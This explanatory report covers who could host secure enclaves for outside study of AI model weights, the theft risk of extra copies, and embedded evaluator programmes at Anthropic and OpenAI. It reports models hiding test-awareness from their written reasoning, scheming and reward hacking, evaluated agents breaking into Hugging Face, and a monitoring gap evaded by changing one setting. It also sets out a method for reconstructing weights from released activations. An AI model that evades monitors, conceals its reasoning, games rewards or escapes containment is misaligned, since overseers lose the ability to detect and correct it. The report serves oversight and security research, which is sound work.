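# Where to host enclaves for outside access to AI model weights, and who should run them

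## What does hosting an enclave involve, and who could do it?

In AI safety research, an enclave is a controlled environment where people outside an AI company can study its model without being able to take away the weights, the billions or trillions of learned numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough computing hardware can run the model, alter it or remove its safeguards, so the company that trained it (the developer) usually keeps them secret. Outsiders then use the model through an interface, sending it text and reading its replies.

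### Why some research needs the weights

Queries and replies are enough for a good deal of testing. Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, explain where they fall short. Suppose an evaluator, meaning the outside person or body that studies the model, wants to know whether a model panders to its users' politics. Test conversations can turn up cases of pandering, but no number of clean conversations rules it out. Interpretability research looks instead at the model's activations, the intermediate values that it computes between prompt and reply. If a classifier trained on the activations cannot tell conservative users from liberal ones, the model has probably not registered the difference and is unlikely to act on it. (The classifier may also just be a weak one, so the evidence is strong rather than conclusive.)

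Fine-tuning tests go further and change the weights. The evaluator trains the model a little more on new examples and checks which abilities surface. Casper and colleagues point to experiments in which a small number of harmful examples undid almost all of a model's safety training. Such tests can indicate what a thief could get the model to do.

Hidden behaviour has become the most pressing reason to examine a model's internals. A model that recognises a test can behave well until the test is over. *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access to Maintain State of the Art* (2026), from the evaluation company Apollo Research, cites Anthropic's analysis of its own model Mythos Preview. The model wrote that it suspected a test in 0.8% of cases, while its activations showed an unwritten suspicion in 6.5%, so someone reading only the text would have missed most of them. Such suspicions can also strongly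 affect behaviour. When Apollo Research and OpenAI deleted them from the written reasoning of OpenAI's o3, the rate of covert misbehaviour rose from 13.2% to 24.2%.

Not every project needs all of this. Bucknall and Trager (2023), in *Structured Access for Third-Party Research on Frontier AI Models*, interviewed AI researchers and found that the access they needed varied greatly from one research area to another. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, sort it into three levels:

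- AL1, or black-box access: the evaluator sends prompts, including to versions of the model without the usual safety training, and reads the replies and the written reasoning.
- AL2, or grey-box access: the evaluator can also fine-tune the model on data of their own, change how it picks its words and see the probability it gave to each.
- AL3, or white-box access: the evaluator can also read and change all activations, read the gradients (which show how a small change in each weight would alter the result) and fine-tune towards any objective they choose.

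A developer can offer most of AL2 through an ordinary remote interface, and Charnock and colleagues think companies could do so today. AL3 is harder to offer, and as of January 2026 they knew of no outside evaluator who had tried white-box methods on a closed model. The argument for enclaves is therefore mainly about AL3.

### Why developers will not hand out copies

Once a developer gives someone a copy of a model's weights, it cannot reliably get the copy back. In February 2023 Meta gave approved outside researchers access to its model LLaMA, and the full weights then appeared on the file-sharing network BitTorrent. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) classes this as accidental exposure, one of seven security risks it lists for outside evaluation. It lists deliberate theft by a state or a competitor first. Developers have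 a large investment to protect, and the most capable models could also help with cyberattacks or weapons. *Auditing a frontier model without seeing its weights* (McCann-Sayles and Verma, 2026), a post for the confidential-computing company Tinfoil, notes that even the size of the weights file can reveal sensitive information.

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) records a settled academic view that deeper access allows more scrutiny and that secure infrastructure can provide that access. It also notes a gap between the infrastructure that is possible and what exists.

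### Guarded rooms and trusted execution environments

The older kind of enclave is a guarded room. Evaluators pass a background check, come to the site, leave their own devices outside and work on locked-down machines with no wireless connection. Casper and colleagues compare this arrangement with the work of the International Atomic Energy Agency, whose 300 or more inspectors visit nuclear facilities in person. Evaluators can have full white-box access and can change plans halfway through an experiment. But whoever runs the machines can read everything on them, so the developer has to trust the staff.

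The newer kind is a trusted execution environment (TEE), a hardware-isolated area of a processor whose contents the machine's operator is not supposed to be able to read. The chip encrypts the area's data in memory and blocks the debugging tools an administrator could otherwise use to read it. It can also produce an attestation, a signed statement of exactly which code is running. According to *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026), the company that runs the machines and the company that made the chip would have to collude to break the protection, so some trust in them is still needed.

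*TRUCE* (2024), a proposal for testing models on secret questions, compares having a trusted third party hold the model and the questions with having a TEE hold them. The two options overlap in practice. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey, points out that the cloud provider must still protect a TEE's hardware against physical attack.

### One session in a TEE

The sequence below combines Trask and colleagues' design with the one in *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), written by the security company Pattern Labs and the AI developer Anthropic.

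1. The developer encrypts the weights and sends them to the site. Without the key the files are useless, so ordinary storage will do.
2. The operator starts the TEE, and the hardware attests. The chip takes a digital fingerprint of each layer of software as it loads and signs the set with a key that only a genuine chip can hold. Developer and evaluator each check the signature, compare the fingerprints with the software they agreed on, and make sure that the statement contains a random number they have just supplied, so that nobody can pass off an old one.
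3. The key holder's system checks the same statement and releases the decryption key in a form that only this TEE can open. The site now has a readable copy of the weights, but only inside the protected memory.
4. The evaluator submits the analysis code. It runs once both sides have approved it. Either side may black out trade secrets in its own code, provided the hidden parts use only functions from an agreed list, none of which can send data out.
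5. The output reviewer checks the results and releases those that may leave.
6. The operator shuts the TEE down. The chip destroys the key to its memory, and what is left there is unreadable.

Only parts of this have run on a closed model. Pattern Labs and Anthropic cover ordinary model use and leave interpretability and fine-tuning out of scope. Trask and colleagues ran such a session on a proprietary Google model, but they used private test questions and did not read the model's activations. *Securing deep third-party frontier AI evaluations*, a 2026 proposal for reading internal signals in a TEE, describes the underlying hardware as ready for production but the evaluation layer on top as a design that still needs to be built and tested.

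### Six roles

Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe three parties. The model owner wants to keep the weights and architecture secret from the other two, and the data owner wants to keep the prompts and replies secret. The service provider, which supplies the machines, wants to be able to assure both that it cannot see any of this. In an enclave for safety research, the model owner is the developer, the data owner is the evaluator, and the service provider is whoever runs the site.

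A chatbot service needs only three parties, but research adds decisions about access, results and publication, so the work of an enclave divides into six roles. The host owns the site and the machines. The operator runs them from day to day, including accounts, logs and repairs. The weights cannot be decrypted without the key holder's consent. The admitter decides which outside researchers get in, the output reviewer decides which results get out, and the publisher decides what is made public. One body may fill several roles. The custodian is the body accountable for the weights while they are in the enclave, whichever roles it fills itself.

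An outside team might want to know whether a model can detect when it is being tested. The team runs 10,000 prompts, records the model's activations, and trains a small classifier, called a probe, to find signs in them that the model has recognized a test.

| Role | What it could block | What it could see | What it could steal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Host | The whole visit, by closing the site or cutting the power | Who comes and when | The machines; from a running TEE, the weights, but only by a physical attack on the hardware |
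| Operator | Any session, by suspending accounts or switching off | In a guarded room, everything; in a TEE, logs and traffic | In a guarded room, the weights; in a TEE, encrypted files |
| Key holder | Any session, by refusing the key | When someone decrypts the weights, and for which software | The weights, if it also gets the encrypted files |
| Admitter | A particular team, by refusing or stalling | The team's names and research plan | Nothing directly, though it could let a thief in |
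| Output reviewer | A particular result, by calling it too sensitive | Every result before release | The findings, and anything they give away about the model |
| Publisher | The public report | The released findings | Nothing of the weights |

The table leaves out the risk that the team itself could steal the weights through its results. A layer of a model multiplies an input vector *x* by a matrix of weights *W* to give an output *y* = *Wx*. Let *d* be the length of *x*. Someone who leaves with *d* independent inputs and their matching outputs can stack them into two matrices, *X* and *Y*, and recover the weights as *W* = *YX*⁻¹. In a large model *d* is in the thousands, and every word or word fragment in a prompt supplies one input, so a few long documents would be enough to recover the layer, apart from rounding errors. Casper and colleagues warn of this kind of reconstruction, and add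 that a ban on sharing weights is neither necessary nor sufficient to prevent it. A sensible reviewer would release the probe's accuracy score but not the raw activations. The reviewer therefore has to understand the research, and could just as easily use the same power to hold back an embarrassing result.

How much power a role carries depends on the design and on which other roles the same party holds. In the scheme of Trask and colleagues, the party that launches the TEE gains only the ability to turn it off. The key that decrypts the weights needs more protection. Pattern Labs and Anthropic consider three places to keep it: the cloud provider's key service, the developer's own machine, or inside the TEE. The key service is the most convenient, but an intruder who takes over the developer's cloud account could rewrite the access rule and decrypt the weights. Charnock, Williams and colleagues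 (2026) recommend in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* that the evaluator keep editorial control over what is published. The developer would get a narrow right to redact sensitive details, and the evaluator would tell readers whether a redaction affects the conclusions.

The parties can also share a role. *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* (2025) describes an early trial, using a small public model, in which Anthropic and the UK government's safety institute could each approve or refuse every computation.

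### Five candidates for custodian

The developer can keep the weights where they are and have outsiders work in its offices, on its systems, as embedded evaluators. Charnock and colleagues count a three-week visit to Anthropic by the evaluation group METR in March 2026 as the first case.

A government safety institute is a state body that tests advanced AI, such as the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) or the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI). In *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, AISI says its mission is to equip governments with an empirical understanding of AI safety.

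A national laboratory is a state-backed research site with large computers and its own security. The nearest precedent for hosting an enclave at one may be the Swiss supercomputing centre CSCS. *Beyond Pre-Training* (2026) describes the centre's plans for environments that hold patient records the centre itself must not be able to read.

A neutral nonprofit would hold the weights of several developers under one set of rules and answer to none of them.

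Commercial clouds such as Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's already rent out machines with TEEs, but Google and some other cloud providers also develop models.

### Five questions to ask of any host

- Would the developer send its weights there? Developer trust depends on what a dishonest employee of the host could take, and on whether the developer can check the safeguards for itself.
- Could an evaluator publish a damaging finding and still get in the next time? That is the test of evaluator independence, and few arrangements pass it now: Brundage and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, observe that outside access still depends on the developer's discretion.
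- Whose courts and officials could demand the weights or the findings, and who would be liable for a leak? Those are the two halves of legal exposure.
- Could a hostile state get at the weights there, and could the host's own government take them over or turn foreign researchers away? National security cuts both ways.
- Who pays, and for what? The cost includes hardware and guards, but Trask and colleagues found that computing overhead was no longer the main obstacle. Legal agreements and the review of code were, and both take up the time of skilled people on each side.

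## Does a copy of the weights at a second site make theft more likely?

The main security argument for keeping outsiders at the developer's own site is that an outside host needs its own copy of the weights. A thief needs only one copy, and each new site adds staff, networks and hardware to attack, while an embedded evaluator works with the copy the developer already has. VentureBeat's *Why Anthropic and OpenAI are obsessed with securing LLM model weights* quotes an October 2023 post in which OpenAI said it shared the weights of unreleased models only with Microsoft, its technology partner.

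The US research organisation RAND (2024) interviewed 32 experts on security and AI and listed 38 ways to steal a model's weights. One is to look for an extra copy that is less secure than the main one. RAND's examples come from outside AI. Thieves stole a US Department of Veterans Affairs employee's laptop, which held personal data on 17.5 million veterans and serving personnel. Attackers took Uber's user data from backups in a less secure system. As a basic security measure, RAND advises AI companies to keep all copies of the weights on a small number of monitored systems.

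The security team had neglected these copies or did not know about them. With an enclave, the developer knows about the copy and has agreed to the site's safeguards. The cases are therefore good evidence against careless copying but weaker evidence against using a second site at all.

### What people at a second site could reach

The risk depends on what each person there can do. Hurel and colleagues studied this for a taskforce at the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence think tank. Google supported the project. The taskforce drew on 39 experts, including staff of AI companies, and held three online workshops between October and December 2025. Its Access–Risk Matrix, published in May 2026, sets types of access against types of risk. "High" means that the access is a main route to the harm, which would be much harder without it. "Medium" means that the access helps noticeably,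 and "low" that it contributes little or only indirectly. The ratings that matter most for an enclave are these:

| Type of access | Theft of the model | Accidental exposure | Tampering with the model | Bypassing its safeguards | Stolen credentials | Access that outlasts permission |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sending queries | Medium | Low | n/a | High | Medium | Medium |
| Reading the internals | High | High | n/a | Medium | Medium | n/a |
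| Changing the internals | Medium | Medium | High | High | Medium | High |
| Infrastructure (the machines and networks) | Medium | Medium | Medium | Low | High | High |

Read access is the only one of the four types of access rated "high" for theft. Even queries are rated "medium", because a competitor can train an imitation on the model's replies. Hurel and colleagues consider write access the most dangerous overall, because it lets an intruder change how the model behaves.

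Evaluators who read or change a model's internals create those risks wherever they work, including at the developer's own site. A second site adds the risk in the bottom row, because the host's technicians have access to machines that run the model. The taskforce described this infrastructure access as the hardest kind to detect and revoke. It worried most about stolen logins and access that nobody cancels. A host can reduce both problems with hardware security keys and accounts that expire automatically.

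The ratings are expert judgement. Hurel and colleagues call them "merely indicative rather than conclusive" and want to replace them with data from real evaluations. A developer can use a "high" rating to see which route a thief would take, but the rating is not a probability and does not measure how often thieves try that route. The taskforce recommends enclaves and TEEs as a defence against theft, and did not conclude that weights should stay at the developer's own site.

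### What the strictest standard would allow

RAND grades security in five levels. A system at Security Level 1 (SL1) can probably stop amateurs, one at SL3 can stop criminal gangs and dishonest employees, and one at SL5 could plausibly stop most of the top-priority operations of the most capable states. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) sets out draft rules for SL5. It is written for AI companies' own facilities and assumes an attacker with the equivalent of 1,000 skilled people, several years and up to $1 billion.

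The draft's central idea is the Weight Enclave, an isolated part of the company's network. Every system that touches the weights of a protected model has to run inside one, whoever is using it. That covers training, ordinary use, fine-tuning and interpretability research. Four rules govern its connections:

- Each Weight Enclave occupies a single physical facility.
- No network link runs directly from one Weight Enclave to another.
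- Hardware limits how fast data can leave.
- Anything too large for that limit travels on encrypted physical media, such as drives, with physical safeguards.

The speed limit works because weights are far larger than most research results. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the weights fill 2 terabytes and the limit is 1 megabit per second. Sending them out would take about 185 days of continuous traffic. Suppose also that the team training a probe on 10,000 prompts records 10,000 activation values for each word or word fragment, at two bytes per value. If each prompt has 500 words or fragments, the recordings come to 100 gigabytes and would take about nine days to send. A finished probe of 10,000 numbers takes up 20 kilobytes and could be sent in a fraction of a second. The team would therefore do its analysis inside the enclave and take out only the findings.

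Thiergart and colleagues have not yet chosen a limit. Some of RAND's experts thought the method extremely useful and compatible with normal work, while others thought it ineffective and very disruptive.

The four rules don't forbid an outside host, since the draft allows several Weight Enclaves at different facilities. But the host would have to meet the whole standard, including a shielded building with no wireless devices and two vetted custodians present at all times to escort everyone else. The developer would have to bring each new version of the model on encrypted drives. The draft also bans interactive coding inside a Weight Enclave, so researchers used to trying a line of code, looking at the result and changing the next line would have to work in batches. All code would need testing and a cryptographic signature before it runs. Evaluators visiting a developer that followed the same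 standard would face the same restrictions.

Two years after RAND judged SL5 out of reach, its *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) describes purpose-built SL5 sites that developers or governments could start building with proven technology. Data diodes, which let data pass in only one direction, help keep the weights in. But the sites are designed to run trained models, with fixed software, few connections and little physical access, so they would suit research with an agreed set of tests better than research in which the tools or the model keep changing.

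Most developers may not be close to this standard themselves. In the May talk *Security*, Thiergart (2025) informally estimated that most leading companies were between SL2 and SL3, and said that some weights were still on researchers' own computers. Companies may have improved since, but the estimate is a reason to compare an outside host's security with the developer's actual security.

### How much risk a second copy adds

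Let *p* be the chance that someone steals the weights from the first site in a given year, and *q* the chance for the second site. If the two risks are independent, the chance of at least one theft is

1 − (1 − *p*)(1 − *q*).

The second site therefore adds *q*(1 − *p*), which is its own risk multiplied by the chance that the first site would have kept the weights safe. All the percentages below are invented, because nobody has published reliable figures for real sites.

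| Sites already in use | New site | Yearly risk before | Yearly risk after |
|---|---|---|---|
| One at 5% | 5% | 5% | 9.75% |
| One at 5% | 1% | 5% | 5.95% |
| Twenty at 1% each | 1% | 18.2% | 19.0% |

Adding a second site that is no more secure than the first nearly doubles the risk of theft, while adding a much more secure one raises it by about a fifth. For a developer that already serves its model from twenty sites, adding another would raise the risk by less than a twentieth.

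These figures are for a permanent copy. If the host held the weights for only four weeks, a yearly risk of 1% would fall to about 0.08%, and the total in the second row would be 5.07%. This holds only if the copy is really deleted afterwards, and RAND cites several companies that disposed of hard drives without properly destroying the data on them. As a second safeguard, a developer using a TEE can refuse to release the key again.

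### Are the risks independent?

They probably are not, and the error can go either way.

Two sites that run the same software can be breached through the same flaw. RAND explains that well-funded attackers look for flaws in widely used software because they can exploit them against many targets. The WannaCry ransomware, for example, infected 200,000 computers in 150 countries. Suppose each site had a 5% chance of theft a year. If any attack that worked on one site also worked on the other, the combined risk would still be 5%, and the second copy would add no risk. The combined risk would be highest, at 10%, if the two thefts never happened in the same year, which is close to the 9.75% for independent risks.

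Installing different software at the second site would keep a single flaw from exposing both sites, but it would not solve the problem. The thief could look for flaws in either site's software and would need to find only one. Using different products helps when an attacker has to get through all of them to reach the weights. Thiergart and colleagues, for example, require two encryption devices from different suppliers on every link between facilities, so that an attacker has to defeat both.

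The formula also assumes that the first site's risk is fixed, but a badly designed second site could increase it. A network link between the two would give an intruder at the host a path to the developer. If that raised the developer's risk from 5% to 6%, adding a host with a 1% risk would bring the total to 6.9%, and the link would have added about as much risk as the extra copy. This is a good reason to ban direct links even at sites well short of SL5. Shared passwords or administrators could also raise the developer's risk.

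A thief who can make only one attempt will choose the weakest site, so a host with better security than the developer would add almost no risk. The most capable states are harder to deter in this way because they could try every site. RAND points out that once they have paid to develop an attack, using it again costs them little, although each use risks exposing it.

Finally, the table compares a second site with having no outside research at all, but the alternative is often to bring the same people into the developer's offices, which adds to the number of insiders. Some of RAND's experts wanted to cut the number of people authorised to access the weights to the low tens, though others thought this unnecessary or unworkable. Suppose admitting outsiders raised the developer's risk of theft from 5% to 6%. Sending them to a separate host with a 1% risk would instead make the combined risk 5.95%,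 which is practically the same. At the separate host, the outsiders would also be working away from the developer's source code and other models.

### Released and unreleased models

The second-copy argument is strongest for models that the developer has not yet released. Such a model is worth the most to a thief, and it may exist at only one or two sites, so another copy is a large proportional increase. Thiergart and colleagues wrote their standard mainly for companies whose models are close to automating AI research. At those companies, a model can be more valuable for internal work than for sale to customers.

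A company that already serves a closed model from many cloud sites will find it harder to justify objecting to one more. In the table, the twenty-first site still adds 0.8 percentage points to the risk of theft, only slightly less than the 0.95 added by the second site at 1%. But the developer has already accepted this kind of risk many times for revenue, so it would need to explain why a site for safety research deserves more suspicion than a commercial one with similar security. A thief would also gain less, because anyone can already use the model through its interface, although stolen weights would still let the thief remove its safeguards and escape monitoring.

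Outside research is most useful before release, when a worrying result can still delay or change a launch. A new host could start with released models to build a track record. For unreleased models, the developer could reasonably demand security at least equal to its own, no network link between the sites, and deletion of the copy when the project ends.

### Keeping the model inside

A host has to contain the model as well as protect it from theft. In July 2026, OpenAI agents that were being evaluated broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Containment is especially important for a research host, which may run versions without the usual safety training or deliberately train a model to misbehave.

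Thiergart and colleagues treat a misaligned model, one that pursues goals its developer did not intend, as an insider threat. They expect defences against hostile states to cover much of the same ground, but their first draft contains no measures designed specifically for this threat. A limit on outgoing data would make it hard for a model to copy its own weights elsewhere, but would help much less against an attack on someone else's computers, which can involve very little data.

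The stronger protection is no outside connection. The draft requires this for the whole SL5 network, and it puts experiments that models run themselves on confined machines outside the Weight Enclave. But isolation can fail. One expert told RAND that even classified networks meant to be cut off from the internet had about 300 unintended communication events a year. In the 2025 talk, Thiergart argued that no containment could hold a superintelligent system indefinitely, but that strong containment would give people time to find something better. The operator of an enclave therefore needs staff who watch what the model is doing, and the authority to stop a session without waiting for the developer or the evaluator to agree.

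## Can evaluators stay independent on the developer's premises?

Embedding evaluators with the developer avoids a second copy of the weights, but the evaluators then work inside the organisation they are judging, use its computers and stay only as long as it allows. Anthropic and OpenAI set up programmes for outside teams in the autumn of 2026, and the terms show how much independence evaluators have managed to negotiate.

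### From the September pledges to the first teams

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published an essay calling on every leading AI company to give a team of outside evaluators ongoing, "employee-like" access. The team would check that the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess the alignment of training processes as well as finished models (central passage quoted in Gyges, 2026, *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*). Amodei committed Anthropic to this without waiting for its competitors. According to Charnock and colleagues, the offer included desks, company laptops and permissions comparable to those of Anthropic's internal risk-assessment teams. On 12 September Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, also promised employee-like access. Elon Musk of xAI and Satya Nadella of Microsoft expressed general support.

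The White House Accord on Super Intelligence commits signatories to less. According to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), the companies that signed pledged to partner with independent external auditors or evaluators, which a company could do without ever letting them into its building. OpenAI presented its own programme as fulfilling the Accord. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, finds this plausible but notes that OpenAI did not mention Altman's stronger pledge, and takes the omission as a sign that the company is retreating from that pledge.

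Earlier visits were short. In March 2026, one METR employee spent three weeks at Anthropic. In July and August, METR and the research group Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI investigating the attack on Hugging Face. On 15 October, Anthropic announced that a METR team had begun work with employee-like access. The team has six members, and Anthropic supplies their equipment and workspace, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic also uses two other evaluators, SecureBio and Accenture, and has held early talks with Hugging Face.

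OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, named four assessors: Apollo Research, METR, the nonprofit research lab Transluce, and the interpretability company Goodfire.

### What the evaluators agreed to

The table compares three of the arrangements. The terms for METR come mainly from its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), and those for the other two come mainly from Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. Mowshowitz quotes further terms from Apollo Research. A dash marks an unconfirmed term.

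| Term | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duration | Ongoing, under Amodei's pledge | Four months | Six weeks from early December 2026 |
| Team size | Six | Six | Not stated |
| Who approves the team | — | — | OpenAI, which can screen for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest |
| Who supplies devices | Anthropic | — | OpenAI |
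| Payment | — | — | None, though OpenAI pays for computing |
| What the developer may redact | Any non-public information | Confidential information, including evidence, but not a finding simply because it is unfavourable | Intellectual property and other non-public information, on request |
| What evaluators may say about redactions | That they happened, and whether findings depended on the missing material | How they affect the conclusions and the reader's ability to judge them | Whether they meaningfully affected the conclusions |
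| Appeal | — | — | OpenAI's contact person, then executives and the Safety and Security Committee |
| Results on internal-only models | — | — | Transluce may not publish them |

OpenAI's older contracts were stricter. *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (OpenAI, 2025) includes excerpts from the company's agreements with outside testers. Testers had to submit anything they wanted to publish for written approval. The contract terms were confidential, and so were the results if the model was still unreleased on the planned publication date. A tester could therefore need OpenAI's permission even to tell readers what restrictions it had accepted. Apollo Research can now explain its conditions and limits publicly, a right it calls "meta-transparency", and Transluce has editorial control of its report.

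Unreleased models are still partly secret. Transluce will work with at least one internal-only model but can publish results only for released ones. This leaves a large gap in public reporting, because the OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face were running on internal models. If Transluce found similar behaviour in a model that OpenAI never released, it could not publish that finding. It will, however, send its full findings to the Safety and Security Committee, an oversight committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

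METR's work at Anthropic has already tested the redaction terms. Boero (2026) reported in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* that Anthropic could not veto the evaluators' conclusions. METR published its highest-level conclusions about risk in November, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative for those conclusions. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information that could help other developers move faster. METR listed the important evidence it could and could not discuss, though it found some redactions hard to describe without revealing what they covered.

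An evaluator can therefore publish an uncomfortable report. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that METR's findings on the use of AI to speed up Anthropic's model development caused concern and led to calls for regulation. But a reader who cannot see the main evidence has to trust METR's judgement. The more a developer redacts, the more the report's value depends on the evaluator's independence.

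### Can they read the weights or activations?

Working on the premises does not automatically give an evaluator white-box access. Much of the work uses checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved at different points in training. An evaluator who can only sample from a checkpoint sends it prompts and reads what it writes. The descriptions of the five arrangements give the following picture:

| Arrangement | Described access | Weights or activations |
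|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Internal tools, with employee-like permissions | Not specified |
| METR at OpenAI | Sampling from checkpoints of one large training run, plus transcripts and monitoring records | Sampling only; no mention of either |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Selected released and unreleased models, checkpoints, training data, monitoring systems, and computing power for its own tests | Not specified |
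| Transluce at OpenAI | A handful of models, their raw written reasoning, selected alignment tests, and transcripts | No mention of either |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | Analysis of model internals on Goodfire's own platform | Internals, which implies activations; weights not specified |

"Employee-like" doesn't specify how much access an evaluator gets, because employees' permissions vary with their jobs. Someone who assesses risk for a developer may mostly read transcripts and never open the model's weights. Transluce says that its own access is not comparable to an employee's. It plans a broader assessment with OpenAI in early 2027.

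Goodfire is the clearest exception, and its access to the model's internals is a notable step for a closed model. But of the teams in OpenAI's programme, it also has the role closest to a supplier's. Its findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, who will use them to improve safety, though Goodfire will also publish what it learns as the work goes on. Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work. He also relays a report in The Information that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion. Goodfire reportedly turned the idea down.

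Charnock and colleagues recommend white-box access to intermediate checkpoints for embedded teams that study alignment. The developer still has to agree.

### What evaluators gain from being inside

When METR visited Anthropic in March, it found flaws that it would not have found in an enclave holding only the model. Anthropic's system for monitoring the AI agents its staff used covered only traffic it recognised as coming from Claude Code, the company's coding tool. According to Charnock and colleagues, METR found that changing a single setting made the agents' traffic appear to come from somewhere else, so it was no longer monitored. METR called this flaw "highly non-obvious" to anyone who did not know Anthropic's systems. It also found a bug that left some calls between agents unmonitored, which Anthropic fixed in less than 24 hours.

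Neither problem was in the weights, so someone could have spent months studying the model's activations in another building without finding either. Anthropic could have built a copy of its monitoring system for outsiders to test, but it would have had to keep the copy up to date, and the outsiders would have had trouble confirming that it matched the original.

Embedded teams can also see a model before it is finished. Until recently, outside evaluators often received only the final checkpoint, shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that this is too late for some of the most serious risks, because the developer may already have been using the model internally for a long time. During that time, a misaligned model could interfere with the training of its successor.

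The finished model may also look better than its earlier versions did. During one stage of training of OpenAI's o3, the share of cases in which the model wrote that it suspected it was being tested rose from 2% to more than 20%. Charnock and colleagues explain that signs of scheming, in which a model appears to follow instructions while secretly pursuing another goal, can also rise during training and then disappear from view. The model may have stopped scheming, or it may have learned to leave the incriminating reasoning out of its text. An evaluator who sees only the last version cannot know that the signs ever appeared.

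The developer's site has its biggest practical advantage when evaluators want to compare checkpoints. A training run can produce many checkpoints, and each is a full set of weights. A separate enclave would need its own copy of every checkpoint being compared, while evaluators at the developer's site can use the files where they are already stored.

Working on site also puts evaluators near the developer's staff. When METR and Redwood Research investigated the Hugging Face attack, they asked OpenAI how it had compiled the data they were reading and requested a fuller set of transcripts. OpenAI let them return twice, which extended the planned two days to six. The same investigation shows that working on site guarantees little. The evaluators could not query the model involved or look directly at the relevant infrastructure data, and they had so much material that they had to leave much of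 the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable.

The best reason to want a second team there early is that the company's own tests can miss problems. Charnock and colleagues cite an Anthropic model called Hacker-Opus, which pursued the rewards used in training rather than the purpose of its tasks. Anthropic's automated alignment tests did not detect severe misalignment in it, although it had a strong tendency to join a simulated version of the Hugging Face attack.

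### What the developer still controls

OpenAI decides which of its models, records and employees the evaluators can reach. METR can set its own priorities and design its own experiments, but only within a selected training run. In the first phase, this is OpenAI's largest run so far of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding desired behaviour. Transluce can ask for more access during its visit, and OpenAI decides whether to give it.

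Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that the scope of the assessors' access was very narrow. Von Arx said that only two of the four groups seemed free to talk to employees at all, and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. Employees can point out what evaluators have overlooked, and their messages can show what worries them when no evaluator is present.

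Apollo Research is allowed to speak to employees whom OpenAI has approved in advance. If anyone else approaches the team, it must inform OpenAI before discussing anything substantive. This rule may have a reasonable security motive, since employees know many secrets unrelated to the assessment. But an employee who thinks managers are ignoring a danger is unlikely to raise it with Apollo if those managers will hear about the conversation first.

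Under a second rule, Apollo Research cannot publish information from a conversation with an employee unless OpenAI formally confirms it or the team establishes it independently. This filters out rumours and misunderstandings, but some of the most useful things an employee could report, such as a warning given in a meeting, may leave no record that an outsider can check. If OpenAI declines to confirm a statement, Apollo Research can say so and explain how that limits its conclusions.

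OpenAI replied that there are no standards for embedded evaluations and that it expects its relationships with the assessors to deepen. It told NPR that assessors can ask to speak to employees who are not on the approved list, and that they have a way to get official statements about things they learn informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads OpenAI's work on outside assurance, wrote that the company was giving deep access to some of its most sensitive tools and models. OpenAI is offering more than it did in 2025, but still well short of what Altman promised in September, because few employees work without Slack and with a list of colleagues they are allowed to talk to.

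Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes one way to limit the developer's control over scope. The developer states its safety claims, and the evaluators try to verify or disprove them and report publicly. The principles concern scheming and the loss of human control over AI, and Apollo Research regards them as a minimum. In the OpenAI pilot, the team will test four claims:

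- Training did not reward the model for subverting its developer's controls.
- Strong tests do not draw out such behaviour.
- The model has not attempted it during internal use.
- Reasoning behind such an attempt would be detectable.

A developer can't easily evade a specific claim. If it withholds the records of internal use, for example, the evaluators can say that the third claim remains unproven, whereas in a general review of "alignment" they could move on to another topic. The method is only as good as the claims chosen, and a developer could leave out the one it doubts most. Apollo Research also warns that embedded evaluation may achieve little if teams lack access or resources, or if their findings have little influence on development decisions.

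### Who can end the visit?

Gyges argues that METR cannot be a meaningful check on Anthropic because Anthropic can take back any authority it gives METR. Gyges also calls METR understaffed and too close to the people it assesses. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a shared research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges compares this with accountancy, where someone who had lived with or dated the people under audit would generally have a conflict of interest.

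Some precautions can partly offset the risk of evaluators growing too close to the developer's staff. Charnock and colleagues suggest rotating evaluators between reviews, requiring them to disclose conflicts of interest, and making them wait before taking a job with the developer or a competitor. Certain senior US bank examiners, for instance, face a one-year restriction on paid work for a bank they supervised. Rotation takes up more of the scarce experts' time, because each new evaluator has to learn the developer's systems. Where there are too few people to rotate, colleagues who work off the premises could periodically review the findings. Long visits increase the need for these precautions, because evaluators form friendships with the staff and start to see problems as they do.

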